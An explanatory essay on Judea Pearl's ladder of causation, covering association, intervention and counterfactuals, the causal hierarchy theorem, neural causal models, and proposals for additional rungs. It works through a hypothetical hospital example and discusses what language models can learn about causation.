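# Pearl's ladder of causation and its extension to how machines learn and reason

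## What the three rungs of Pearl's ladder are

The ladder of causation is a ranking of questions about cause and effect into three rungs, devised by Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles. Rung 1, association, covers questions such as whether patients who take a drug recover more often than patients who don't. Rung 2, intervention, covers questions such as whether more patients would recover if doctors gave everybody the drug. Rung 3, counterfactuals, covers questions about how a past case would have gone if something had been different, such as whether a patient who took the drug and recovered would have recovered without it. Pearl's shorthand for the rungs is seeing, doing and imagining.

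In conversation, people switch between these questions without noticing. This is a mistake because the answers can point in opposite directions. For example, in one hospital it could be true that patients who get a drug recover less often than patients who don't, that giving the same drug to everyone would raise the recovery rate, and that a patient who took it and recovered would probably have recovered without it.

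The ladder belongs to causal inference, the study of what follows from interventions. According to *Causal Inference* (2025), an overview of the field's three main frameworks, causal conclusions need assumptions that the study of associations does not. Much of Pearl's contribution is to specify which extra assumptions each rung needs.

### Where the ladder comes from

Most of the ideas in the ladder are older than the ladder itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* traces causal modelling to the 1920s and above all to the American biologist Sewall Wright. The idea behind rung 2 comes from economics. In 1943 Trygve Haavelmo represented an intervention as a change to the equations of an economic model, and in 1960 Strotz and Wold made this explicit and called it "wiping out" an equation. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa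 and colleagues, 2020) gives Pearl's account of how he connected this idea with diagrams. At a 1991 congress in Uppsala, he watched Peter Spirtes show a slide of how a causal diagram changes when someone manipulates one of its variables. Pearl has credited that slide and the economists' equations with opening up the subject for him.

In the opening chapter of *Causality* (2000, second edition 2009), *Introduction to Probabilities, Graphs, and Causal Models*, Pearl ranks predictions, interventions and counterfactuals as three levels and illustrates them with a sprinkler and a pavement. The prediction question is whether the pavement would be slippery if we find the sprinkler off. The intervention question is whether it would be slippery if we make sure the sprinkler is off. The counterfactual question is whether it would have been slippery had the sprinkler been off, given that the sprinkler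 is on and the pavement is not slippery.

Pearl ranks the three rungs by how much one must know to answer questions on each. Predictive questions require only a joint distribution, which describes how often each combination of values occurs. Questions about interventions also require a causal structure, which describes what affects what. Counterfactual questions further require information about the exact form of the effects or about the factors left out of the model.

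The ladder image came later, in *The Book of Why* (2018), a popular book Pearl wrote with Dana Mackenzie. They took their approach from Alan Turing, who proposed to classify a thinking system by the questions it can answer, but they used three grades instead of Turing's two, human and not human. They liked this approach because it let them skip the old argument about what causation is and focus on what a causal reasoner can do. They also put the learning machines of their day on rung 1, and researchers have since tested whether language models belong there. Bareinboim and his co-authors renamed the ranking the Pearl Causal Hierarchy and mostly write "layer" instead of "rung".

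### Three questions, three formulas

A capital letter such as X stands for a variable, and the lowercase x stands for one of its values. P means probability, and the vertical bar means "given that".

Rung 1 questions have the form P(y | x), the probability of y given that we see x. Pearl and Mackenzie's example is how likely a customer who bought toothpaste is to buy dental floss as well. A shop can answer this by picking out the toothpaste buyers in its sales records and calculating the share who also bought floss. It doesn't need to know whether buying toothpaste leads people to buy floss, buying floss leads them to buy toothpaste, or a trip to the dentist leads them to buy both.

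Rung 2 questions have the form P(y | do(x)), where do(x) means that somebody sets X to x from outside rather than just observing that value. For example, what would happen to floss sales if the shop doubled the price of toothpaste? Sales records from past weeks when toothpaste cost twice as much could mislead, because a shortage may have raised the price at every shop in those weeks. If only one shop doubles its price, its customers can go to another.

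Rung 3 questions have the form P(y_x | x′, y′), the probability that Y would have been y had X been x, given that X was in fact x′ and Y was in fact y′. For example, would a customer who bought toothpaste at the normal price still have bought it at double the price? Pearl gives other examples in an undated note, *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy*, including whether Kennedy would be alive had Oswald not shot him.

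Rung 3 needs the subscript in y_x because do(x) alone can't separate the imagined outcome from the real one. *Causal Machine Learning*, a survey of the field by Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), explains that a counterfactual involves the outcome twice, once as it was and once as it would have been. With do alone, the patient's question becomes the probability that she fails to recover, given that she goes untreated and recovers, which is contradictory.

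### One hospital, a thousand patients

A hypothetical example illustrates the three formulas. A hospital sees 1,000 patients with some illness, half of them severely ill and half mildly ill. Doctors treat a severe patient with probability 0.8 and a mild one with probability 0.2. A severe patient recovers with probability 0.2 if untreated and 0.4 if treated, while a mild patient recovers with probability 0.7 if untreated and 0.9 if treated.

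| Group | Patients | Recovered | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe, treated | 400 | 160 | 0.40 |
| Severe, untreated | 100 | 20 | 0.20 |
| Mild, treated | 100 | 90 | 0.90 |
| Mild, untreated | 400 | 280 | 0.70 |
| All treated | 500 | 250 | 0.50 |
| All untreated | 500 | 300 | 0.60 |

The drug adds 0.20 to the chance of recovery among both severe and mild patients. Yet it looks harmful in the bottom two rows alone, where half of the treated patients recover, against six in ten of the untreated. This is Simpson's paradox, which Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), in *Causal Inference in Statistics*, define as an association that holds in a whole population and reverses in every subpopulation.

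The 0.50 and the 0.60 are the correct answers to a rung 1 question. An insurer who knows only that a patient got the drug should put the patient's chance of recovery at 0.50, because getting the drug is a sign of being badly ill. But a doctor would be wrong to use the same two numbers to decide whether to prescribe it.

### Structural causal models

For the doctor's question Pearl uses a structural causal model. This is a set of equations, one for each variable of interest, and each equation gives the value of its variable from that variable's direct causes and from factors nobody observes. In the formal definition of Bareinboim and his co-authors a model has four parts: the unobserved background variables U, the variables V that the model explains, the functions that produce each member of V, and a probability distribution over U. For the hospital:

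Z ← f_Z(U_Z), where Z is severity

X ← f_X(Z, U_X), where X is treatment

Y ← f_Y(X, Z, U_Y), where Y is recovery

U_Z is whatever made the illness severe or mild. U_X is whatever besides severity leads a doctor to prescribe or not. U_Y is everything else about the patient that affects recovery, such as her age or how well she slept. In this hospital, the three are independent of one another. Each patient has one set of U values, and the equations determine everything else about her from those values. The only randomness in the model therefore comes from our not knowing U. Pearl credits this picture to Laplace, who thought that nature's laws are deterministic and that randomness only reflects what we do not know.

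A causal diagram has an arrow from each cause to each of its effects. The hospital's diagram has arrows from severity to both treatment and recovery, and from treatment to recovery.

Each equation in a structural model has a direction, from cause to effect, so y = 2x and x = y/2 are different claims about the world even though they are equivalent in algebra. Kaddour and colleagues illustrate this with an espresso machine. The boiler pressure determines the reading on the built-in barometer, so the reading is an excellent guide to the pressure. But breaking the barometer and forcing its needle to zero would not change the pressure.

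Each equation also describes a separate mechanism, so one can change while the others stay the same. Pearl calls this autonomy, and it is an assumption that can fail. In his example, a government fixes the price of a product, which removes the equation for how producers set prices and leaves the equation for what households buy. But households may react to the price control itself, for instance by hoarding, and the modeller must then add that reaction to the equations.

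### The do-operator and confounding

The do-operator, written do(X = x), replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves every other equation unchanged. On the diagram, this erases all the arrows that point into X.

Under do(treated), every patient in the hospital gets the drug, so severity no longer affects who is treated. Half of the patients are severe and recover with probability 0.4, and the other half are mild and recover with probability 0.9, so P(recovered | do(treated)) = 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.65. The same sum for do(untreated) is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.45. Treating everyone instead of no one therefore raises the recovery rate by 20 percentage points, even though the rate in the hospital's raw records is 10 points lower for treated patients than for untreated ones.

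A randomised trial performs the same surgery physically. The experimenters assign the drug by coin flip instead of by the doctor's judgment. Because the coin flip has no link to severity, comparing the two groups directly gives 0.65 and 0.45, apart from sampling error.

The plain comparison in the hospital's records was misleading because of a confounder, a common cause of two variables that can make them move together even when neither affects the other. The confounder here is severity, which makes treatment more likely and recovery less likely. Kaddour and colleagues describe a doctor who gives expensive treatments to very ill patients and cheap ones to healthy patients. Even if the treatments work equally well, the expensive ones will be associated with worse outcomes.

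Confounding can also make a drug look better than it is. Bareinboim and his co-authors describe a made-up population in which a drug helps people with a natural resistance to a disease and harms everyone else, while doctors mostly prescribe it for a symptom that only resistant people show. Among those who take the drug, 74% survive, compared with 32% of those who don't. But if everyone took it, only 25% would survive, compared with 40% if no one did.

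In *"The Book of Why" by Pearl and Mackenzie*, a largely sympathetic review, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2019) doubts that the do-operator makes sense as a general construct. One way to understand this doubt is that do(X = x) can be ambiguous when there are many ways of bringing X about. In the calculation above, do(treated) means that the drug gets into the patient and nothing else about her changes. Forcing a pill on someone who objects to it on religious grounds might affect her recovery in other ways, and a modeller who expects such side effects has to include them in the model. This seems manageable for drugs, but it is much harder to say what the intervention would be for variables such as a person's sex or a country's level of democracy. A model will still produce a number for these variables, but the meaning of that number is only as precise as the definition of the intervention.

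### Identification

The calculation of 0.65 started from known equations, but real hospitals have only records. Using those records to answer a higher-rung question requires identification, which means showing that the answer follows from the lower-rung data together with stated causal assumptions.

In the hospital it does follow, and the argument is short. Replacing the doctors' judgment with a rule changes how patients come to get the drug, and it changes nothing else. The share of severe patients, P(z), stays the same. So does the recovery rate for each combination of treatment and severity, P(y | x, z), because the mechanism behind recovery is untouched. Both quantities are sitting in the records. Multiply them and add up over the values of Z:

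P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z)

This is the adjustment formula. It helps to put it next to the ordinary rung 1 quantity, which one can expand in the same way:

P(y | x) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z | x)

The gap between seeing and doing in this example comes entirely from the weights used in the last step. Of the treated patients, 80% are severe cases, so the rung 1 figure is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.50. The adjustment formula uses the share of severe cases in the whole hospital, which is 50%, and gives 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.65.

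If the hospital kept no record of severity, nobody can evaluate the formula, though another measured variable can sometimes be used instead. But Kaddour and colleagues stress that if an effect is not identifiable, no amount of data will isolate it. Data from more patients would only make the estimate of the wrong number more precise.

The other danger is using the wrong diagram. Suppose Z were blood pressure at the end of the study instead of severity at admission, and the drug affected blood pressure. Then there would be no arrow into treatment, nothing would need adjusting, and the causal effect would be the plain comparison of 0.50 with 0.60. The drug would now be harmful on average, even though every number in the table is the same. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing when the nurses measured Z.

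Working this out by hand is impractical for diagrams with many variables, but there are general methods. In 1995 Pearl published the do-calculus, three rules for rewriting expressions that contain the do-operator into expressions that don't. By 2006 computer scientists, including Pearl, had proved that the rules are complete: if no sequence of them removes the do-operator, the effect is not identifiable from observational data under that diagram. Bareinboim (2025) describes the result as a kind of engine that takes a query, a model encoding the assumptions, and the available datasets, and determines whether the query can be computed from them.

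### Computing a counterfactual

Would a patient who got the drug and recovered have failed to recover without it? The figures 0.65 and 0.45 are averages over everybody, but her being treated suggests that she was severely ill, and her recovery suggests that she was fairly robust.

Pearl's method for using such information has three steps, which Pearl and Mackenzie illustrate with a firing squad. A court orders an execution, a captain signals, two soldiers fire and the prisoner dies. Either bullet would have been enough. We can ask whether the prisoner would be alive if soldier A had decided not to shoot. First, we infer from the prisoner's death that the soldiers fired, and from this that the captain signalled. Second, we change only A's shot and leave the rest of the past as it was. Third, we work out what follows. The captain still signals, soldier B still fires, and the prisoner still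 dies.

The steps are abduction, action and prediction. Abduction means updating the probabilities of the unobserved factors U given what happened. Action means replacing the equation for X with the hypothetical value, as with do. Prediction means running the altered equations forward with the updated probabilities for U.

For the hospital patient, this requires specifying the form of the recovery equation, which was unnecessary on the two lower rungs. In the model where treatment never harms anyone, each patient has a frailty score U_Y, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and recovers if the score is below a threshold. For severe patients the threshold is 0.2 without the drug and 0.4 with it. For mild patients it is 0.7 without the drug and 0.9 with it. These thresholds reproduce the recovery rates in the table. Because the drug only raises the threshold, every patient who would recover without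 it would also recover with it, an assumption usually called monotonicity.

1. Abduction. The table has 250 patients who were treated and recovered, 160 severe and 90 mild, so the chance that this patient was severe is 0.64. If she was severe, her frailty score lies somewhere below 0.4. If she was mild, it lies below 0.9.
2. Action. Set treatment to "untreated". The bars drop to 0.2 and 0.7.
3. Prediction. If she was severe, she now fails to recover when her score is between 0.2 and 0.4, which is half of the range still open to her. If she was mild, she fails when it is between 0.7 and 0.9, two ninths of the range. The answer is 0.64 × 1/2 + 0.36 × 2/9 = 0.40.

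So the chance that the drug made the difference for her is 0.40, and more likely than not she would have recovered anyway. Pearl points out in his note on the hierarchy that a civil court treats a defendant as the cause of an injury if, more likely than not, the injury would not have happened but for the defendant's action. A drug company claiming credit for this patient's recovery would fail that test, even though its drug helps patients on average in both severity groups.

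A shortcut confirms the number. If nobody were treated, 450 of the 1,000 patients would recover, but 550 actually did. Since the drug never harms anyone, the 550 include all of the 450, and the drug must have rescued the other 100. That is 100 of the 250 treated patients who recovered, or 0.40. The same reasoning works for regret. Of the 200 untreated patients who did not recover, 100 would have recovered with the drug, so the chance for any one of them is 0.50.

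The weak point is the no-harm assumption. Equations in which the drug saves some patients and kills others can match every row of the table and every possible trial result while giving a different answer for this patient. Pearl, citing Philip Dawid, notes that some statisticians have dismissed counterfactual questions as metaphysical for this sort of reason. He replies that law, science and ordinary speech are full of counterfactuals, and that people agree about them too often for the questions to be meaningless.

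A model that determines the answers on rung 3 also determines those on the lower rungs, a property called containment. Without the evidence about what actually happened, P(y_x | x′, y′) becomes P(y_x), which is another way of writing P(y | do(x)). With no intervention, the model gives the ordinary probabilities of rung 1. Full knowledge of a lower rung does not in general determine the answers on the rung above. This property is called strictness, and Bareinboim and his co-authors have proved it for almost all structural causal models.

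### Ways of learning

Pearl's ladder ranks questions, but several of the proposals that extend it concern learning paradigms. A learning paradigm here means what data the learner gets, when it gets them, and who chooses them.

In supervised learning, a learner gets examples with the right answers and fits a rule that reproduces them. From the hospital's records without severity, it will learn 0.50 and 0.60. That rule stops being right if the doctors change how they prescribe. This is an instance of distribution shift, a change between the conditions a system was trained in and those it is used in. Kaddour and colleagues mention that birds in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, tend to appear with trees and boughs in the background, and that classifiers trained on it are more likely to mislabel the same object against a different background.

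In reinforcement learning, the learner acts, receives a reward or penalty, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. A program that chose treatments itself, partly at random, and observed the results would learn that the drug helps. Bareinboim and his co-authors accordingly list supervised learning beside rung 1 and reinforcement learning beside rung 2. The pairing is only a rough guide, because a good deal also depends on where the data came from. A supervised learner trained on records from a randomised trial will arrive at 0.65 and 0.45, which are rung 2 answers, while a reinforcement learner trained only on logs of what the doctors did can be misled by the confounder.

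Few-shot learning means learning something new from a handful of examples, as when a system trained on data from many hospitals has to adapt to another one from five patient files. Continual learning means learning things in sequence without losing the old ones. This is hard for neural networks because the adjustments that fit new material tend to overwrite what the network learned before. Few-shot continual learning means learning a long sequence of new things from a few examples of each, without forgetting the earlier ones.

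Curiosity, in machines, is a drive to seek data because they are informative and not because a task rewards them. A curious program in the hospital might try the drug on the kind of patient whose response it predicts worst, even when a safer choice would score better today. (One sees why hospitals do not leave this to programs.)

Analogical reasoning means carrying a pattern of relations from a known case to a new one with different objects. Large fires bring out more fire engines and do more damage, so the streets with the most engines suffer the worst losses, but nobody concludes that the engines cause the damage. Someone who understands the hospital example can see that fire size corresponds to severity and the engines to the drug, and can work out what to adjust for without any data about fires.

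## Why data from one rung cannot answer questions on the next

Pearl's ranking matters largely because no amount of rung 1 data can settle every rung 2 question. Bareinboim and colleagues proved this limit with the causal hierarchy theorem, which appeared in print in 2022. They built pairs of models that agree on all the data from one rung and disagree on the next. The example of the hospital with 1,000 patients includes such a pair for each gap between rungs.

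### From seeing to doing

Suppose the hospital never records how ill its patients were. Its records then contain only four counts. Of the patients who got the drug, 250 recovered and 250 did not. Of those who did not get it, 300 recovered and 200 did not.

The equations from the previous section, with severity now unobserved, produce these four proportions and imply that the drug raises the recovery rate by 20 points. In a second model, doctors prescribe by coin flip, and a patient recovers with probability 0.5 if treated and 0.6 if untreated. This model produces the same proportions, but in it the drug lowers the recovery rate by 10 points. In a third model that also fits, a hidden factor sorts patients into four kinds and determines both whether the doctor prescribes the drug and whether the patient recovers, so the drug has no effect.

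Such models can disagree widely about the drug's effect. Half of the patients went untreated, and the records don't show what the drug would have done for them. If it would have cured none of them, the recovery rate with everyone treated is 0.25, and if it would have cured all of them, the rate is 0.75. By the same reasoning, the rate with nobody treated lies between 0.30 and 0.80. The drug's effect is the difference between these two rates, so it could be anything from −0.55 to +0.45. With two yes-or-no variables, this range is always exactly 1 wide and includes zero. Records of treatment and recovery alone therefore cannot show whether a drug helps or harms, however many patients they cover.

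A lack of correlation does not show that a treatment has no effect. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a population in which half the patients take a drug and half recover, with recovery equally common in those who take it and those who don't. These data fit both a model in which the drug does nothing and one in which treating everyone would raise the recovery rate from one half to three quarters. In the second model, the drug would help a quarter of all patients, but none of them take it.

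### From doing to imagining

If the hospital also recorded severity and could run as many randomised trials as it liked, it could answer the rung 2 question by finding that 65% of patients recover if everyone gets the drug and 45% if nobody does. It still could not tell whether a particular patient who took the drug and recovered would have recovered without it.

The earlier answer of 0.40 came from the no-harm model, in which each patient has a single frailty score. In a rival model, each patient has two unrelated scores, one with the drug and one without. A severely ill patient recovers with probability 0.4 if treated and, independently, 0.2 if untreated. For a mildly ill patient, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.7. Every recovery rate is the same as before, so the two models predict the same records and the same result for every possible trial. They differ in how many of the 1,000 patients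 would recover only with the drug, only without it, either way, or not at all.

| | No-harm model | Independent-scores model |
|---|---|---|
| Recover with or without the drug | 450 | 355 |
| Recover only with the drug | 200 | 295 |
| Recover only without the drug | 0 | 95 |
| Recover in neither case | 350 | 255 |
| **Recover if everyone is treated** | 650 | 650 |
| **Recover if nobody is treated** | 450 | 450 |
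| **Chance that the drug made the difference for a treated patient who recovered** | 0.40 | 0.62 |

The patient was severely ill with probability 0.64, and in that case she would have failed to recover without the drug with probability 0.8. She was mildly ill with probability 0.36, and in that case that probability is 0.3. Her overall probability of not recovering without the drug is therefore 0.64 × 0.8 + 0.36 × 0.3 = 0.62.

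The two answers fall on opposite sides of the "more likely than not" standard used in civil courts. Other models that fit the same data can give any answer from 0.40 to 0.76, and the no-harm assumption gives the lowest.

Two models that fit the same trial data can also give opposite answers to a counterfactual question. Suppose half of the patients in each arm of a trial recover. In one model from Bareinboim and colleagues, half of the population recovers with or without the drug and the other half never does. In another, half recovers only with the drug and half only without it. A patient who took the drug and died would certainly have died without it under the first model, but would certainly have lived under the second.

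### The theorem

Turning these examples into a theorem requires defining what each rung can express. Rung 1 statements use only probabilities of the form P(y). Rung 2 statements may also use outcome probabilities under an intervention, P(y_x). Rung 3 statements may use the joint probability of several such outcomes under different settings, as in P(y_x, y′_x′). Statements on every rung can combine these probabilities with arithmetic, inequalities and the logical words "and", "or" and "not". For example, "The drug raises the recovery rate by at least 0.1" is a rung 2 statement, and "At least one patient in ten recovers only with the drug" is a rung 3 statement.

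Two models agree on a rung if exactly the same statements of that rung are true in both. Write M ~ᵢ M′ when M and M′ agree on rung i, let M* be the true model, and let Ω be the set of all structural causal models with the same observed variables. Rung j *collapses* to a lower rung i, relative to M*, if

M* ~ᵢ M implies M* ~ⱼ M, for every M in Ω.

Anyone who knew all the rung i facts could build any model that fits them and read the correct rung j facts from it.

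According to the causal hierarchy theorem, the rungs almost never collapse. Formally, models that agree on rung 3 count as the same model, and each resulting class is encoded as a list of numbers between 0 and 1. The set of models for which any collapse occurs has Lebesgue measure zero in this space.

The proof has two parts. The part about rungs 1 and 2 holds without exception. Whatever the true model is, there is an alternative model with the same rung 1 facts and different rung 2 facts. If at least one variable in the true model affects another, the alternative has a single hidden factor that drives everything, and no variable affects any other. If the true model contains no effects, the alternative adds an effect that does not show up in the records, as with the patients who never get the drug that would help them.

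For rungs 2 and 3, the rival has to match the result of every experiment, which is harder. One solution is to move a small share of patients out of the group that recovers either way, and an equal share out of the group that recovers in neither case. One share goes into the group that recovers only with the drug, and the other into the group that recovers only without it. The recovery rates with and without the drug each lose one share and gain one, so no trial can detect the swap, but the rung 3 answers change. The independent-scores model applies exactly this swap to 12% of the severely ill and 7% of the mildly ill. Most of the technical work is in ensuring that the swap doesn't change the result of any intervention on any variable in a larger model.

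### What "almost never" means

Lebesgue measure generalises length, area and volume. A set of measure zero takes up no room, just as a line takes up no area in a square. A dart thrown at the square could land on the line, but the probability is zero. Likewise, a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of having a collapse. The swap gives some idea of why. The swap and its reverse are both impossible only if at least two of the four groups in the table are exactly empty, and a random draw will not produce an exact zero.

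Data from rung 2 can sometimes answer questions on rung 3. If everybody recovers with a drug and nobody recovers without it, a trial also shows what would have happened to each patient under the other treatment. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) describes another exception, in which the causal model is a language model's text generation. The prompt has no causes inside that model, so seeing a prompt and setting it give the same distribution of outputs. The paper treats the random choice of words as pure chance, with nothing hidden that carries over from one prompt to another, so the distribution of what the model would have written under a different prompt is the distribution of what it does write under that prompt. The three rungs still differ in meaning, but they give the same numbers for questions that condition only on the prompt.

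It seems to me a fair but limited objection that nature does not draw its mechanisms at random, so we can learn little from "probability zero" about the mechanisms that actually exist. A second version of the theorem helps address this.

In *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, Ibeling and Icard (2021) proved that even unlimited samples from every conceivable experiment cannot verify a hypothesis strong enough to license arbitrary counterfactual conclusions from experimental data. The no-harm assumption is an example. A trial can refute it by finding a group of patients in which the drug lowers the recovery rate, but no trial can confirm it, because the independent-scores model predicts the same results. Even if a million out of a million patients recover on the perfect drug, the true recovery rate could be slightly below 1. The range of possible rung 3 answers is then so small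 that, for practical purposes, the trial has settled the matter.

Working with coarser variables does not help either. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) contains a version of the theorem for models that merge many detailed variables into a few broad ones, and the models in which the rungs collapse again have measure zero.

### Containment and strictness

The table of patient groups illustrates the two properties that make Pearl's rungs a hierarchy. The sizes of the four groups are enough to calculate the recovery rates with and without the drug (containment), but the rates are not enough to calculate the group sizes (strictness).

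Containment means that the full answer on a higher rung determines the answers below it. The single figure 0.40 is not a full answer, so it does not determine the 0.65 or the 0.45. Containment also does not imply that a person or machine that is good at counterfactual questions will be good at the easier ones, because it is a relation between sets of facts, not between skills.

For one level to rank above another, the higher must determine the lower (containment), and the lower must not determine the higher (strictness). Celsius and Fahrenheit readings determine each other, so they have containment without strictness, and neither scale ranks above the other. People's heights do not determine their weights, which looks like strictness, but their weights do not determine their heights either, so neither contains the other.

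A richer language does not always create a higher rung. Bareinboim and colleagues compare the sizes of the sets of whole numbers, fractions and real numbers. There are more real numbers than fractions, but exactly as many fractions as whole numbers, even though the fractions include the whole numbers. Similarly, researchers who study direct and indirect effects use nested counterfactuals, such as whether a patient would have recovered without the drug if her blood pressure had been what it would have been with the drug. These do not form a fourth rung, because one can translate every such statement into an ordinary rung 3 statement that is true in exactly the same models.

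Strictness guarantees only that some questions on the upper rung stay open, not all of them. Even the records without severity rule out an effect of +0.60, and with severity and the right diagram, the adjustment formula gives the effect exactly. Bareinboim and his co-authors warn against reading their theorem as a general impossibility result for causal inference. In practice, the theorem means that the extra information must come from data on the higher rung or from assumptions.

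### Neural causal models

A large enough neural network can approximate any function as closely as one likes. But Xia, Lee and colleagues (2021) proved in *The Causal-Neural Connection* that, even with unlimited hospital records to train on, such a network is not guaranteed to reproduce the hospital itself, including the effect of the drug.

"The Causal-Neural Connection" (2021) defines a neural causal model as a structural causal model in which each equation is a neural network and the unobserved factors are random numbers between 0 and 1. For any structural causal model, there is a neural one that matches it on all three rungs. But the hierarchy theorem still applies, so for almost any true model, some neural causal model fits the rung 1 data perfectly and gives different answers from the true model on rung 2.

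In the hospital without severity records, three networks fit the records equally well, even though the drug's effect is +0.20 in one, −0.10 in another and zero in the third. Training on those records therefore cannot determine which effect is correct. Using a bigger network or ten times as many patients would not change this.

Xia and his co-authors use a causal diagram to constrain neural networks that could otherwise fit the data equally well but give different answers about interventions. Each variable's network receives only that variable's direct causes as inputs, and two variables that may have an unobserved common cause share a random input. Networks that satisfy these constraints can still reproduce every rung 2 answer of the true model. Those that fit the data all give the same value for an effect exactly when the do-calculus can identify that effect from the diagram and the data.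 The networks can then estimate the effect using the causal knowledge in the diagram.

This gives a way to check whether an effect is identifiable. Two copies of the network are trained on the same data, one pushed towards the smallest possible effect and the other towards the largest. If both copies reach the same value, the data and the diagram determine the effect, and that value is the answer. Otherwise, the effect is not identifiable. For the hospital without severity records, two perfectly trained copies would end up at −0.55 and +0.45.

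Xia and colleagues tried the method on simulated data from eight models, giving it the correct diagram each time. In the four models where the effect was identifiable, the gap between the copies slowly shrank towards zero. In the other four it grew and stayed large. One of those four has the same structure as the hospital without severity records, with a treatment, an outcome and an unobserved common cause, and the method correctly classified its effect as unidentifiable throughout training. For comparison, they trained an ordinary generative model that treated P(y | x) as P(y | do(x)). More data improved its fit to the records, but it got the effect wrong in every identifiable case except the one where the two quantities are equal.

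*Neural Causal Models for Counterfactual Identification and Estimation* (Xia, Pan and Bareinboim, 2022) extended the approach to rung 3, using any mix of observational and experimental data. For the patient who took the drug and recovered, the two copies of the model should settle at 0.40 and 0.76, and a user would learn that the question has no single answer without a further assumption.

Other neural methods reach the upper rungs by assuming more. *Counterfactual Identifiability of Bijective Causal Models* (2023) reviews several. Some assume that the diagram is known, some assume that there is no unobserved confounding, and some restrict the form of the equations. These assumptions may be reasonable, but anyone who relies on the output also relies on them. Kaddour and colleagues note that such assumptions often cannot be tested with the data at hand, and that some cannot be tested with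 any data.

Data from different rungs can lead to different decisions about which system people should use. Bareinboim and colleagues give an invented example in which patients choose between a human doctor and an AI physician. Among patients who choose the AI, 90% survive, compared with 80% of those who choose the doctor. A regulator who saw these figures might switch everyone to the AI, but survival would then be 89%, compared with 94% if everyone saw the doctor. A randomised trial would show that the doctor is better overall. But patients who lean towards the AI do better with the doctor (98% survive, against 90% with the AI), and patients who lean towards the doctor do better with the AI (85% against 80%). The best policy is to give each patient the option they would not have picked, which brings survival to 95%. A standard trial would not identify this policy because it averages over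 what patients would have chosen.

### What the theorem leaves open for language models

In *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, Fokoué (2026) draws a much stronger conclusion from the theorem, arguing that systems that learn only from observational data, including virtually all current large language models, are "provably restricted to Level 1 inference".

The proof does not extend that far, because "observational data" can mean two things here. The hospital's records are observational data about the drug. A language model's developers also collect journal articles passively, but an article about a randomised trial of the drug contains the numbers 0.65 and 0.45, which are rung 2 facts about the drug. A model that has learned from the article can report them without contradicting the theorem, because the rung 2 knowledge was in its training data.

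*Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) points out that scientific text, such as textbooks, is full of sentences about what happens when somebody clamps a variable or cuts a connection. A language model learns the patterns in these sentences without running any experiments, and the patterns follow real causal structure because the writers understood it. Fokoué allows that apparent causal reasoning in these systems could come from regularities in the training data, but denies that this would be genuine causal understanding. That may be so, but the theorem concerns only which answers the data determine, not whether a system understands them.

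The same limit applies when nobody has done the experiment. Suppose the only text about a new drug is a million discharge notes, none of which mentions severity. A language model trained on those notes is in the same position as the network with the four counts. It could still make a guess, possibly a good one, by assuming that the new drug works like similar drugs it has read about. Writers also make mistakes, and a model can learn a false causal claim as easily as a true one.

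Pietsch (2026) argues in *Words as Difference Makers* that language models do more than repeat other people's causal claims. On this account, they are exposed to words in an enormous range of contexts and learn which changes in wording affect what follows, much as an experimenter varies one circumstance at a time. The parallel helps explain why models need so much varied text. But an experimenter controls what else changes between two trials, while a language model cannot control the contexts it is trained on. Comparing two contexts isolates the effect of one difference only if nothing else relevant differs, which is the kind of assumption the theorem requires. The differences are also between texts, so what they reveal about drugs depends on how well the writers understood drugs.

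## Proposals to add or divide rungs

Researchers have proposed adding a rung above Pearl's ladder, adding one below it, and dividing the existing rungs. Each proposal has to meet the same two conditions as the original ladder, containment and strictness.

### A fourth rung for "why"

In *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality* (2020), the economist Guido Imbens writes that he would have liked a fourth rung for "why" questions, such as why Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008 or why a stock went up last year. He notes that *The Book of Why* opens with a list of example questions, none of which starts with "why". Answering a "why" question means starting from an outcome and looking for its causes, whereas most causal research starts from a cause and studies its effects. Imbens thinks "why" questions are related to rungs 2 and 3 but "not quite the same".

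A 2019 table by Pearl, reproduced in *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (Wu and Wang, 2026), lists "why" among the typical questions of rung 3, next to "Was it A that caused Y?"

Rung 3 can answer a "why" question that comes with a list of possible causes. Suppose someone asks why a treated patient in the hospital recovered, and the possible causes are the drug and the mildness of her illness. In the no-harm model, the drug made the difference with probability 0.40. She was mildly ill with probability 0.36, and if so, there is a 5/9 probability that she would not have recovered from a severe illness, assuming that the doctors would still have treated her. So mildness made the difference with probability 0.20. Both numbers are ordinary rung 3 answers. Rung 3 already settles all such questions, so a fourth rung made of them would not be strictly higher.

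The Lehman Brothers question is harder because the economist isn't given a list of possible causes. If the patient recovered because a nurse spotted an infection, and the model has no variable for infections, no calculation on any rung will find the reason unless someone thinks to add that variable. Imbens is right that this kind of question differs from those on rungs 2 and 3, but it doesn't belong above them, because a higher rung must also be able to answer the questions below it. Knowing everything that caused one patient's recovery would not tell us the recovery rate if everyone were treated.

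### Causal discovery as Rung 0

In *Causal Evaluation of Language Models*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2024) added a rung below Pearl's first as part of a benchmark for language models. Their Rung 0 is causal discovery, which means working out what affects what, or in Pearl's terms, finding the diagram. They added it because they consider discovery a fundamental phase of causal reasoning and because numbering it makes it easier to refer to.

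Placing causal discovery below association is harmless as a benchmark label but wrong as a ranking. If discovery belonged there, complete rung 1 knowledge would reveal the causal diagram, but the hospital's records, when they omit severity, fit diagrams both with and without an arrow from the drug to recovery. The diagram doesn't determine the records either, since it contains no numbers, so neither ranks below the other.

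Discovering the arrows in a causal diagram needs information from higher rungs. Experiments reveal most arrows, because if setting X changes how often Y happens, then X affects Y. But if half of all patients recover only with a drug and the other half only without it, a trial finds the same recovery rate with and without the drug. Detecting that arrow requires rung 3 information about how the same patient would have fared under the other treatment.

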